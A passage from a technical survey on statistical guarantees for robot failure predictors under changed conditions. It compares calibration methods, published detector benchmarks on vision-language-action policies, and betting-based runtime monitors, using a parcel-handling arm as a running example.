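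The limit on errors also covers all runs, not just failures. If the policy fails in 2% of runs, a missed-failure rate of 5% means missing a failure in 0.1% of all runs. Even for a simple class with d = 100, n must reach 100 million before √(d/n) falls to 0.1%. Constants and logarithms in the full formula would change that number, but it is far more runs than a robot company could collect.

Searching for a disagreeing predictor can also be computationally hard. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) lets the learner accept or decline a whole deployment. The learner tests unlabelled inputs from both the training and the new conditions, and if they pass, the predictor is guaranteed to make few errors in the new conditions. The test must accept when the two input distributions are the same. Efficient algorithms exist for simple classes such as halfspaces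 (predictors that separate cases with a flat boundary) when the training inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, which camera images do not.

Early algorithms of this kind could refuse an entire deployment because of a tiny change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents versions that accept small changes. But neither kind of refusal helps when the gripper pads have hardened, because the predictors all wrongly agree that a familiar parcel is safe.

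### When a mentor can answer before the robot acts

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a system that can't safely learn by trial and error because some mistakes are irreparable. The system has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and they multiply these chances together instead of averaging them. A robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. To stay safe over a long period, the system has to reduce its risk per round over time.

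The system can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's answer for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, in the sense that reusing it lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The algorithm learns from past answers. It asks again in a few random rounds and whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a sufficiently similar situation. Their agent chooses its own actions, but a safety layer could use the same approach with only two actions, letting the policy continue or starting the fallback.

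If similarity is the only assumption and the mentor might follow any rule at all, every algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help in a constant share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's rule also comes from a class that a program could learn when mistakes are harmless, the share of rounds with a question approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, and the system's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. This guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it doesn't protect against the robot dropping a parcel if the mentor would have let it fall.

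The number of questions can be very large when a situation takes many measurements to describe. If two situations count as similar only when each measurement falls in the same tenth of its range, two measurements give 100 groups of similar situations and six give a million. A robot with a camera needs a much shorter description of the scene that still preserves the differences that matter for safety. A transparent slippery coating breaks the assumption, because two parcels can look almost identical but need different answers when the coating is on only one of them.

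The mentor also has to answer in time, which is harder when a fleet sends many questions at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, but requires stronger assumptions.

Deciding when to ask for help is difficult in practice too. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh et al., 2024) tested the idea in simple video games. In one of them, the coin was always at the right-hand wall during training, so training didn't distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall. A simple rule, to ask after a long time on a level without finishing it, produced better-timed requests than sophisticated novelty detectors did. But a robot whose first mistake is irreversible would ask too late under that rule.

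### When a list of hypotheses includes the truth

The conformal methods limit an average over many cases, whereas Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, 2024) try to limit the probability that one particular action will cause harm. Their system assigns prior probabilities to a list of hypotheses about how the world works, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Because the true hypothesis is unknown, before each action the system calculates the highest probability of harm under any plausible hypothesis. It blocks the action if that probability is too high.

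The proof has to show that the true hypothesis always stays among the plausible ones. In a simple version of the method, the system counts a hypothesis as plausible if its updated probability is above δ × P, where P is the true hypothesis's prior probability. The chance that the true hypothesis ever falls below this threshold is at most δ. This is because 1 divided by its updated probability doesn't increase on average, so misleading evidence can only rarely push that probability far down. The data don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution, so the robot's own choices may affect what it sees next.

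Suppose the engineer has two hypotheses about the new wrapping. If it is ordinary paper, the arm drops 1% of the parcels, and if it is slippery, the arm drops 60%. She gives the slippery hypothesis a prior probability of 10%. The true hypothesis therefore has a prior of at least 10%, and she accepts a 5% risk of error, so the system takes into account every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.5%. At first it has to use the 60% chance of a drop, so it lets the arm lift such parcels only under supervision.

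| Successful supervised lifts | Probability that the wrapping is slippery | Limit on the chance of a drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1% |

After four successful lifts, the system drops the hypothesis that the wrapping is slippery, and the limit falls to 1%. If the wrapping is slippery, the chance of four successful lifts in a row is 2.6%, which is within the accepted risk.

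The calculation needed so few lifts because the engineer made strong assumptions. If the coating becomes slippery only below 5 °C, neither hypothesis is true, and four lifts on a warm day would lead to a false limit of 1%. She can add hypotheses, but this lowers the prior probability of each. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the system has to consider any with a probability above 5 in 100 million, so it stays cautious for much longer.

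For a camera-guided robot, the list of hypotheses would have to cover nearly everything that could affect a run, and nobody can calculate exact probabilities over so many. An approximation might leave out the one hypothesis that predicts harm, and the proof would then no longer apply. Bengio and colleagues present the method as theory and leave open how to turn it into a practical safeguard.

### Choosing an assumption

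The choice depends mainly on which assumption the engineer can support with evidence from outside the calibration data. For the parcel depots, customers' shipping records could support the weights, and the gripper's maintenance records could show whether a safety margin is also needed. When a single failure would be intolerable, she should not rely on a method that becomes cautious only after observing failures it missed.

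| What the engineer knows or can obtain | Method | Guarantee | Data needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures from the new conditions | Ordinary conformal calibration | 5% of failures missed on average | 19 new failures, or 59 for 95% confidence | Conditions change again |
| How much more or less common each situation will be | Weighted calibration | The same average limit for the new mix | Old failures, often several times the usual number, plus the new frequencies | A situation is new, or a familiar one has a different outcome |
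| A limit on the total change among failures | Calibration with a safety margin | The average limit for any change within the margin | For a 2% change and a 5% target, 33 old failures | The limit is a guess, or is as large as the target |
| Failures from several past sites | The most cautious of the sites' thresholds | The average limit for any mixture of those sites | 19 failures from each site | The new site has its own kinds of failure |
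| The outcome of every case soon afterwards | Adaptive calibration | A long-run average only | A steady supply of outcomes, including after alarms | One failure is irreversible |
| A simple class containing a predictor that is correct in both conditions | Declining cases where predictors disagree | Few errors on all new cases combined | Many labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones | Familiar inputs have new outcomes, or the system declines nearly everything |
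| A reliable mentor, and similar situations that need similar answers | Asking before acting | A chance of avoiding catastrophe that approaches the mentor's | Answers in time, and very many if situations are complex | Situations that look alike need different answers |
| A list of hypotheses that includes the true one | The worst prediction among plausible hypotheses | A limit on harm for each action | Prior probabilities and exact updating | The truth is not on the list |

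## How failure predictors have performed outside their calibration conditions

An engineer who moves a predictor to a new place often can't support any of these assumptions, so they need to know how much accuracy predictors lose in practice. Several studies measured this in 2026 on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of the predictors tested need the policy's internal activations or weights, so the buyer of a closed policy couldn't use them as published, but a few of the methods compared need only the policy's actions.

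### Unseen tasks and unseen skills

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested VLA-TuG, a small network that takes the policy's activations at each step and outputs a failure score. Their main tests used NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy on 218 simulated tasks, and the policy failed in 58% of its 2,180 runs. They always trained and calibrated VLA-TuG on some of the tasks and tested it on the others. In one version, they held out all the tasks for one skill, such as pushing a button or stacking objects, and repeated this for each of eight skills.

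Their early-detection score counts only alarms raised no later than the failure. It is the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%, which they set by varying the threshold. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised an alarm at the start of randomly chosen runs would score 20.

| Detector | What it reads | Familiar skills | Held-out skill |
|---|---|---|---|
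| VLA-TuG | Internal activations | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| SAFE (version with memory) | Internal activations | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Internal activations | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| STAC | Repeated samples of the policy's plans | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| ActProbe | Actions and the instruction | 20.3 | 13.6 |

VLA-TuG's score fell by more than 40% on the unseen skill, but it still did better than the other detectors. The Mahalanobis method had the highest score on familiar skills but did worse than random alarms on the unseen one. A buyer who tested only on familiar skills would therefore have chosen a detector that was almost the worst at handling the change. The method measures whether the current activations are closer to those from failed training runs or to those from successful ones. On a new skill they may be far from both, in which case the comparison gives little information about failure.

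STAC and ActProbe, which don't need activations, performed about as well as random alarms even on familiar skills. Podolinsky and colleagues re-implemented every competing method, so the original versions might do better.

A new task can reduce the score as much as a new skill. When VLA-TuG's training data included the skill but not the task, its score fell from 67.9 to 40.2. For new combinations of familiar skills, objects and places, it fell from 67.0 to 47.0. All three losses are large, but their order doesn't mean much because the tests used different sets of unseen tasks, and some tasks may be harder to predict.

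On a real robot arm with eight tabletop tasks, VLA-TuG scored 47.6 on familiar tasks and 25.8 on unseen ones, where SAFE scored 25.1. This lead is too small to rely on, partly because Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, set the failure times from videos of the runs. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every failure time one second later, SAFE scored slightly higher than VLA-TuG. The same shift did not change VLA-TuG's rank on the 218 simulated tasks.

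VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, which could help a robot choose a fallback, but its predictions for held-out skills were usually wrong. Its accuracy on those skills, averaged over the kinds of failure, was 20.3%, compared with 14.3% for always predicting the most common kind.

### Which part of a failed run to learn from

Podolinsky and colleagues trained the same network with four ways of labelling the steps of a failed run. In every version, all steps of successful runs counted as safe.

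| Steps that count as failing | Earlier steps | Later steps | Familiar skills | Held-out skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the failure | – | Left out | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| The whole run | – | – | 52.1 | 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before the failure | Safe | Left out | 46.4 | 25.5 |
| The last 2.4 seconds and everything afterwards | Safe | – | 30.6 | 17.0 |

Leaving out the steps after the failure raised the score on the held-out skill from 21.6 to 39.0, which is good evidence for ending the training data at the failure.

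More surprisingly, the score improved when the early part of a failed run, where the robot may still look normal, counted as failing. One possible reason is that 37% of the failures in these tests involved the wrong object, and on average they happened less than six seconds into the run. Well before the gripper reaches an object, the activations may show which one the policy has picked. The early-detection score also gives full credit for an alarm in the first second, so a network can score well by recognising scenes in which the policy usually fails.

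The result may not carry over to other policies. The differences were smaller on a smaller set of ten tasks. With the π0.5 policy, labelling the whole run as failing gave a higher score on unseen tasks (52.0 against 47.9), but scores varied between repetitions by more than this 4.1-point difference.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue that the early steps of a failed run should count as normal, because labelling them as failing blurs the difference between normal behaviour and failure. Their detector, which also reads the policy's activations, first learns from rough labels based on the policy's actions. These labels treat plans that contradict each other and very small or very large movements as signs of failure. People then label individual moments only in the runs where the detector is least certain, which saves a lot of labelling. They tested this method on 500 simulated runs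 for each of three policies and report that it improved detection of both failing runs and the moment of failure.

The two groups disagree mainly because their detectors have different goals. FailureSpot is designed to identify the moment when a run goes wrong, while VLA-TuG is designed to raise an alarm before that moment. When Podolinsky and colleagues built their own version of FailureSpot and counted only alarms raised in time, it scored 19.6 on held-out skills, about the same as random alarms. No public code was available, so this score may understate the original's performance. VLA-TuG's goal is the relevant one for a drone that needs half a second to stop.

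Ma and colleagues set their alarm threshold from successful runs of familiar tasks, so any guarantee covers only false alarms on those tasks.

### Certified limits on unseen tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues set VLA-TuG's threshold using Learn then Test, which can limit false alarms and missed failures together and returns no threshold if the data don't support both limits. They required 90% confidence and repeated the procedure in 14 experiments with different held-out tasks or random splits. Each calibration set contained 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes. For each false-alarm limit, they report the highest detection target the method could certify in at least half of the experiments.

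They compared this with two conformal thresholds set from successful runs, one constant and one time-varying. The table shows how many experiments met each limit on unseen tasks.

| False-alarm limit | Target for failures detected in time | Experiments certified | False-alarm limit held | Detection target held | Constant threshold: false-alarm limit held | Varying threshold: false-alarm limit held |
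|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 of 14 | – | – | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

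Podolinsky and colleagues summarise these results as showing that the false-alarm limits certified by Learn then Test held in 40% to 86% of cases, against at most 21% for the other methods. Their full results are less one-sided. The varying threshold met the 15% limit in 4 of 14 experiments (29%), and both conformal thresholds met the 10% limit in more than 21% of experiments, while Learn then Test certified nothing at that limit. The percentages for Learn then Test also exclude the 4 to 7 experiments that it did not certify at the other limits. Counted over all 14 experiments, it certified a limit that then held in 29% to 43% of them, still more than either conformal threshold achieved at those limits.

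Small samples partly explain the refusals to certify. The procedure starts its search from 40 thresholds and divides the accepted 10% risk among them, so each test allows a risk of only 0.25%. At that level, showing that a threshold's false-alarm rate is below 10% requires no false alarms if there are 66 successful runs, and at most one if there are 90.

#### A margin instead of protection

Most of Learn then Test's advantage on unseen tasks seems to come from the margin it leaves below its false-alarm limits. With a 20% limit, its thresholds caused false alarms in only 10.4% of successful runs on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks the rate rose to 15.5%, still under the limit on average, and the system detected 37% of failures in time. A constant conformal threshold with a 10% limit did almost the same on unseen tasks, with 15.6% false alarms and 35% of failures detected in time. These averages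 cover different experiments, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that an engineer could get much the same effect by calibrating a constant threshold to half the false-alarm rate she can accept. Neither method gives any assurance that the margin will be large enough for the next change.

Even on familiar tasks, the constant threshold kept the false-alarm rate within the 20% limit in only 57% of experiments. This is roughly what a guarantee on the average rate allows, since the rate averaged 19.2%, though Podolinsky and colleagues treat it as a weakness. Learn then Test has a stronger guarantee, and its limits held in every certified experiment on familiar tasks.

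#### How much 14 experiments can show

The certified limits are loose for a safety layer. A detection target of 35% allows the system to miss up to 65% of failures, compared with 5% in the earlier examples. The 20% false-alarm limit held in five of the seven certified experiments and the detection target held in four, so both held in somewhere between two and four experiments.

Five successes in seven experiments would be compatible with a true share between 29% and 96% even if the experiments were independent. They aren't, because some of the 14 experiments reuse the same unseen tasks, leaving only ten distinct sets. All the experiments also use the same policy and simulator. Podolinsky and colleagues say the shares indicate trends, not precise rates. The perfect record on familiar tasks is also weak evidence, since seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true share as low as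 65%.

They also calculate a lower bound on the chance that an alarm is correct. With the 20% limit and the 35% target, the bound is 71%, but only because the policy fails in more than half of these runs. For a policy that fails in 5% of runs, the same two rates would give a bound of only about 8%.

### Adding changed scenes to the data

An engineer who expects certain changes can include examples of them in the predictor's data. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST* with SAFE, which reads the policy's activations. In simulation, they reran the policy with extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction, such as "lift" instead of "pick up". On a real arm, they also changed backgrounds and objects. They used these runs to train the classifier and set its threshold. The tests on the real arm included new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different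 starting positions.

The main results use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of failures that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Setting | SAFE | SAFE with changed scenes | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 policy | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA policy | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
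| Real arm, π0 policy | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST policy | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The changed scenes improved the detector in all four settings. But for the π0 policy on the real arm, always predicting failure would have scored much higher than the improved detector, with an F1 of 0.73. That score implies that about 58% of the test runs failed, because always predicting failure gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the failure rate.

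F1 gives no credit for leaving successful runs alone, so it favours constant alarms when failures are common. A higher F1 score doesn't make a constant alarm the better choice, because a robot that always stops does no work. The comparison still reveals a weakness in the improved detector. The table's figures are averages over nine thresholds, from strict to very permissive, and the detector scored below 0.73 at every one. It scored 0.67 at the most permissive threshold. If its alarms there were at least as accurate as random ones, it must have missed more than a fifth of the failures.

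#### An unusual measure of accuracy

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. Normally the curve covers every possible threshold, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Their published figure is the area under only the part of the curve that covers the thresholds they tested. On this measure, an alarm that is always on scores 0, because it produces a single point with no area under it.

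This AUC depends on the range of false-alarm rates covered as the threshold changes. If the rate goes from 10% to 90%, guessing scores 0.40 and perfect detection scores 0.80. If it goes only from 10% to 50%, guessing scores 0.12 and perfect detection scores 0.40. For the π0 policy on the real arm, the AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.38 when the scenes changed. The increase may reflect better predictions, a wider range of false-alarm rates, or both, and neither value is comparable to the usual 0.5 for guessing.

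#### Which changes to include

More variety did not always help. In further simulations, Rajaprakash and colleagues added different lighting, coloured and marble tabletops, and instructions in the passive voice or with a negation. Detectors with all of these changes generally did worse than the one with only extra objects and reworded instructions. One exception was the AUC for the π0 policy, which improved. An engineer therefore has to test each added change rather than assume it makes the predictor safer.

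Training failure classifiers in simulation instead of on real runs looks promising for real robots. A classifier trained this way and calibrated on changed scenes with a real arm had an F1 of 0.52, slightly higher than the 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on real runs.

Rajaprakash and colleagues say their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. The new threshold suits one mixture of ordinary and changed scenes, and even for that mixture it limits only false alarms, because it comes from successful runs.

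### Detecting failures by disagreement

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a detector that makes four copies of the policy, each with small random changes to its weights. At each step, the original and the copies receive the same images and instruction. The copies should choose nearly the same action if the training data included many similar situations, so strong disagreement suggests that the policy is extrapolating. The detector raises an alarm when the disagreement, averaged over five steps, passes a threshold.

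The tests covered 6,000 runs of π0.5 in LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. Accuracy is again the chance that a failing run gets a higher score than a successful one. Averaged over 12 sets of tasks, it was 0.87 for the altered copies, 0.84 for FIPER's entropy measure and 0.81 for the spread of repeated action samples. Someone who can query a closed policy repeatedly could use either of the last two, so on this benchmark, not having the weights lowers accuracy only slightly.

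The averages include some very poor results. In one set, with objects in new positions, the altered copies scored 0.64, the entropy measure 0.43 and the repeated samples 0.48. A novelty detector that compares activations with groups of familiar ones scored 0.37 on that set and below 0.5 on two others. In all three, it tended to rate successful runs as more unusual than failing ones.

#### Why these results look better than VLA-TuG's

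In LIBERO-PRO, an alarm counts as correct whenever it comes during a failing run, even after the failure. Counting late alarms seems to make a big difference for detectors that read only actions, judging by Podolinsky and colleagues' data. On their smaller set of ten tasks with the π0.5 policy, moving every failure time two seconds later raised STAC's early-detection score on unseen tasks from 36 to 53, so many of its alarms must have come within two seconds after the failure. An owner who wants to prevent damage needs a score that counts only alarms that come in time to prevent it.

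#### Good ranking with a bad threshold

A score can rank runs well in new conditions even when its old threshold no longer works. The LIBERO-PRO thresholds came from 50 successful runs per task group in ordinary conditions. When some objects changed appearance, the entropy measure scored failing runs higher than successful ones 85% of the time. But with the old threshold, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failing runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged) was only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. A change that raises or lowers all the scores together can have this effect. New calibration runs could correct the threshold without changing the detector.

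Tuning the altered copies also requires some failures, although the method involves no training. On a real arm that puts a cup in a box, accuracy over 20 successful and 10 failing runs depended heavily on the size of the random changes. It was 0.75 with the best of five sizes and 0.40 with the largest. The best size was one-sixth of the size used in simulation, so an engineer can't simply copy the setting from one robot to another.

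After tuning on a green cup, the researchers tested the arm with a black one, in 30 successful and 20 failing runs. The altered copies scored 0.86, and random network distillation, a novelty score, scored 0.95. Novelty may have worked well here because most unusual situations in a single simple task are also difficult. Changing the cup's color is also a much narrower change than those in LIBERO-PRO, where the same novelty score averaged 0.74.

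### Accuracy on repeated starting positions

A failure predictor can score very high because the test runs closely resemble the training runs. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle while the OpenVLA policy attempted five simulated tasks. The policy's success rate fell from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple classifier on the policy's activations to recognise the last steps before a failure.

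Within failed runs, the classifier scored steps shortly before the failure higher than earlier steps 97% of the time. A comparison method that measured how much the policy's actions changed under small image shifts did so 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the classifier may have memorised particular runs or learned how far along a run is. Mahato and Ren say their results don't show that the classifier can predict failure on independent runs.

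Shifting the camera image instead of covering it reduced the classifier's score from 97% to 69% without retraining. This test reused the tasks and starting positions, so the score could drop further in a new place. A third change, to the colours of the image, caused no failures in 100 runs. That test therefore couldn't measure how well the classifier detects failures, though it could still show how many false alarms a harmless change causes.

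The classifier also raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run when nothing covered the camera. Some of these may have been justified, because the policy failed in 43% of such runs. Most of the false alarms probably come from how Mahato and Ren set the threshold. They chose it so that 5% of individual steps would exceed it, which is 15 steps in a 300-step run. Setting it from the highest score in each successful run would have limited the share of runs with a false alarm.

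## Checking the guarantee while the system is in use

Each parcel the arm handles gives some evidence of whether the depot still matches the calibration data. To use this evidence, an engineer has to decide which changes matter. Unfamiliar camera images are no better a guide to this than they are for predicting single failures. A monitor separate from the failure predictor checks for the changes that matter. "Alarm" still means the predictor's signal during a run, and "warning" means the monitor's signal that the guarantee may no longer hold.

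### Testing whether performance has worsened

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, test whether a robot performs worse than it did in its training conditions. They train the policy with a PAC-Bayes bound on its average cost, which for a robot arm is its failure rate. Then they run it n times in the new conditions. If the average cost there exceeds the bound by τ, the chance of a result at least that bad, had conditions not worsened, is at most

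exp(−2nτ²).

In one experiment, a robot arm had learned to grasp mugs, with a bound of 10% on its failure rate. Five failures in ten new attempts would exceed that bound by 40 percentage points. The test calculates a chance of about 4% for an excess this large if the bound still held, which is low enough for a warning at the usual 5% level. When bowls replaced the mugs, the test gave a warning after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm.

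The performance test rarely flagged a harmless change in one drone simulation, where the obstacles were different but the policy did about as well as before. It flagged 0.1% of the data sets from this setting, while two novelty detectors that read the network's outputs flagged 98.6% and 100%. The performance test also detected wind from a fan, which doesn't show in the drone's depth images. But ten real flights through narrower gaps weren't enough for a warning at the 5% level. Small losses of performance take much longer to detect. According to the formula, detecting a rise in the arm's failure rate from 10% to 20% would take about 150 attempts.

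Users of a closed policy can't get a bound on its failure rate from training it, but they can calculate one from their own calibration runs. For example, if the policy failed in 20 of 200 runs, its failure rate is at most about 14% with 95% confidence.

To check the guarantee, the engineer has to count the predictor's mistakes, because a test of the policy's failure rate can still give the wrong answer about the predictor. If the arm drops twice as many parcels in the familiar way, the test gives a warning even though the missed-failure rate hasn't changed. In the earlier example with the new wrapping, the missed-failure rate rose from 5% to 37%, but the share of dropped parcels rose only from 2% to 3%. Even an exact test would need around 700 runs to have a 50% chance of detecting that increase in drops.

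### Tests that an engineer can read at any time

Farid, Veer and colleagues designed their test for a single batch of runs, so an engineer who keeps repeating it will eventually get a false warning. If she runs a test with a 5% false-warning rate on fresh data every month, and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false warning in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Sequential tests based on betting avoid this problem. Suppose the predictor's makers claim that it misses at most 5% of failures. An engineer starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each failure, bets all her money against the claim. Her money is multiplied by 4 if the predictor misses the failure and by 0.842 if it raises an alarm in time. At a miss rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842, which is about 1, so she can't expect to gain, and at a lower miss rate she can expect to lose.

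| Failure | Predictor | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm in time | $0.84 |
| 2 | Missed | $3.37 |
| 3 | Alarm in time | $2.84 |
| 4 | Alarm in time | $2.39 |
| 5 | Missed | $9.55 |
| 6 | Alarm in time | $8.05 |
| 7 | Missed | $32.18 |

She gives a warning when she has at least $20, which here happens at the seventh failure. By Ville's inequality, a player who can't expect to gain has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The 5% limit therefore holds for as long as the monitor runs, however often she checks the total. The failures don't have to be independent, but the claim has to hold for each new failure given everything before it.

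The multipliers determine how quickly the test gives a warning. She chose 4 and 0.842 because they make her money grow fastest if the true miss rate is 20%, in which case a warning typically takes about 21 failures. If the true rate is 10%, her money tends to shrink with these multipliers, and she may never get a warning. Multipliers of 2 and 0.947 suit a 10% rate, but a warning then takes about 145 failures. She can also put 50 cents on each pair of multipliers, in which case a warning typically takes about 24 failures at a 20% rate and 180 at a 10% rate. If the policy fails in 2% of runs, 180 failures take about 9,000 runs.

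After a long period without trouble, the test takes longer to detect a change. After 100 failures at a 5% miss rate, the first kind of bet typically leaves the bettor with less than a hundredth of a cent. If the miss rate then jumps to 20%, she needs about 89 more failures to reach $20. She can shorten this delay by holding some money back and regularly starting new bets with it. A one-cent bet started when the rate changed would need about 54 failures to reach $20.

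A warning may come from an unlucky calibration set rather than a change in conditions. With 30 failures, about one engineer in five gets such a set. An engineer who wants a warning to mean that conditions have changed should test against a high-confidence limit, which is 9.5% for 30 failures.

### Monitors that learn from every step

A robot takes thousands of steps for every failure, so a monitor that uses each step can gather evidence sooner than one that waits for failures. Three papers from October 2026 apply betting tests at each step to check a mathematical certificate of safety or a model of how the system behaves, rather than a failure predictor's miss rate.

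A barrier certificate assigns every state a danger value that is never below 0 and is at least 1 in unsafe states. If the value doesn't rise on average from one step to the next, a robot that starts at 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Engineers can train a neural network to produce such values, but the network may be wrong from the start or become wrong when the surroundings change. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bets at each step that the danger value will rise. The monitor reads the robot's state and doesn't need access to the policy's weights.

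The monitor was tested on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, with faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 runs. Stopping the arm at each warning reduced this to 19 runs, but only with a lower warning threshold early in each run, which raises the limit on false warnings from 10% to about 27% per run. With the ordinary threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. In some runs it left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to give a warning.

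The false-warning limit covers one run at a time, because Cao and colleagues restart the betting with every run. At 5% per run, a thousand runs could produce 50 false warnings on average. They suggest dividing a total allowance among the runs, which slows later warnings. The limit also applies only while the certificate is valid. In one simulated system with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs produced a warning although none became unsafe. Cao and colleagues leave the theory of detection delay to future work.

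*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how long a monitor takes to warn of a violation, but under strict conditions. The violation has to persist, and the size of the monitor's bet has to suit it. The certificates use a value that must fall, or at least not rise, on average. If the average evidence per observation is at least 0.1 on the paper's scale, a monitor that starts with all its betting money on the right bet has a 95% chance of giving a warning within about 4,800 observations. If the average is only known to be at least 0.01, the limit rises to about 480,000 observations.

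Weak faults were hard to detect in their experiments too. When they reduced a controller's output by 5%, the certificate was invalid throughout every run, but their three monitors gave warnings in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. With a 20% reduction, all three detected the fault in every run. The monitor that gave more weight to past observations from similar states did much better than the other two when the fault affected only some states. It detected an 8% heating loss in a simulated building in all 50 runs, and the others detected it in none. Giacobbe and colleagues also reserve some betting money to start new bets.

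The third paper, *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026), tests models that give a range for each probability. In one example, a simulated robot moves along a line. The model predicts that a step to the right succeeds 65% to 85% of the time, but wind has raised the true rate to 95%. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip triggers a warning after about 67 steps. A bolder bet, which multiplies the money by 1.18 after a success, has a higher average return but loses everything at the first slip.

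The monitor's inputs can matter more than the choice of bet. In a version with 13 positions, a monitor that learned about each position separately took about 2,100 steps to detect the wind. One that could use the robot's coordinates took about 350, because the wind was the same everywhere. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, as the permitted chance of a false warning approaches zero, their method becomes nearly as fast as the best fixed bet of its type. The proof does not guarantee a warning within a given number of steps. In their tests, the false-warning rate stayed below 5% in all 148 cases where the model was correct.

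### Detecting harm with and without labels

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) covers models in general. It follows *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) in looking only for changes that raise a model's expected loss by enough to matter. The bigger the rise, the shorter the expected delay before detection, as with the 21 and 145 failures above. For a failure predictor, the loss could be 1 for each missed failure and 0 for each timely alarm.

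Such a test needs a label for each case, and labels may be late or expensive. Farid, Veer and colleagues suggest that future tests might use predicted costs, so that they could detect a change before a robot fails. A label-free test replaces labels with predictions from an error estimator, a second model that predicts whether the first one was wrong.

Suppose the failure predictor misses a failure in 0.1% of all runs. The error estimator flags 90% of those runs and mistakenly flags 1% of the others, so it flags about 1.1% of runs in total. Now suppose the new wrapping raises the share of runs with a missed failure to 1.1%. If the estimator also flags 90% of the new failures, it flags about 2% of runs, and the monitor can detect the rise. If it recognises none of the new failures, it still flags about 1.1%, and the monitor cannot detect the elevenfold increase in missed failures. New lamps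 in the depot could cause a false alarm by doubling the estimator's mistaken flags.

The label-free test therefore needs two assumptions about the estimator. The estimator's mistaken flags must not become more common in the new conditions, or the limit on false warnings no longer holds. It must also flag enough of the new errors, or the test won't detect the harm. Unlabelled data can't confirm either assumption, for the same reason that pictures of the wrapping couldn't show whether it was slippery.

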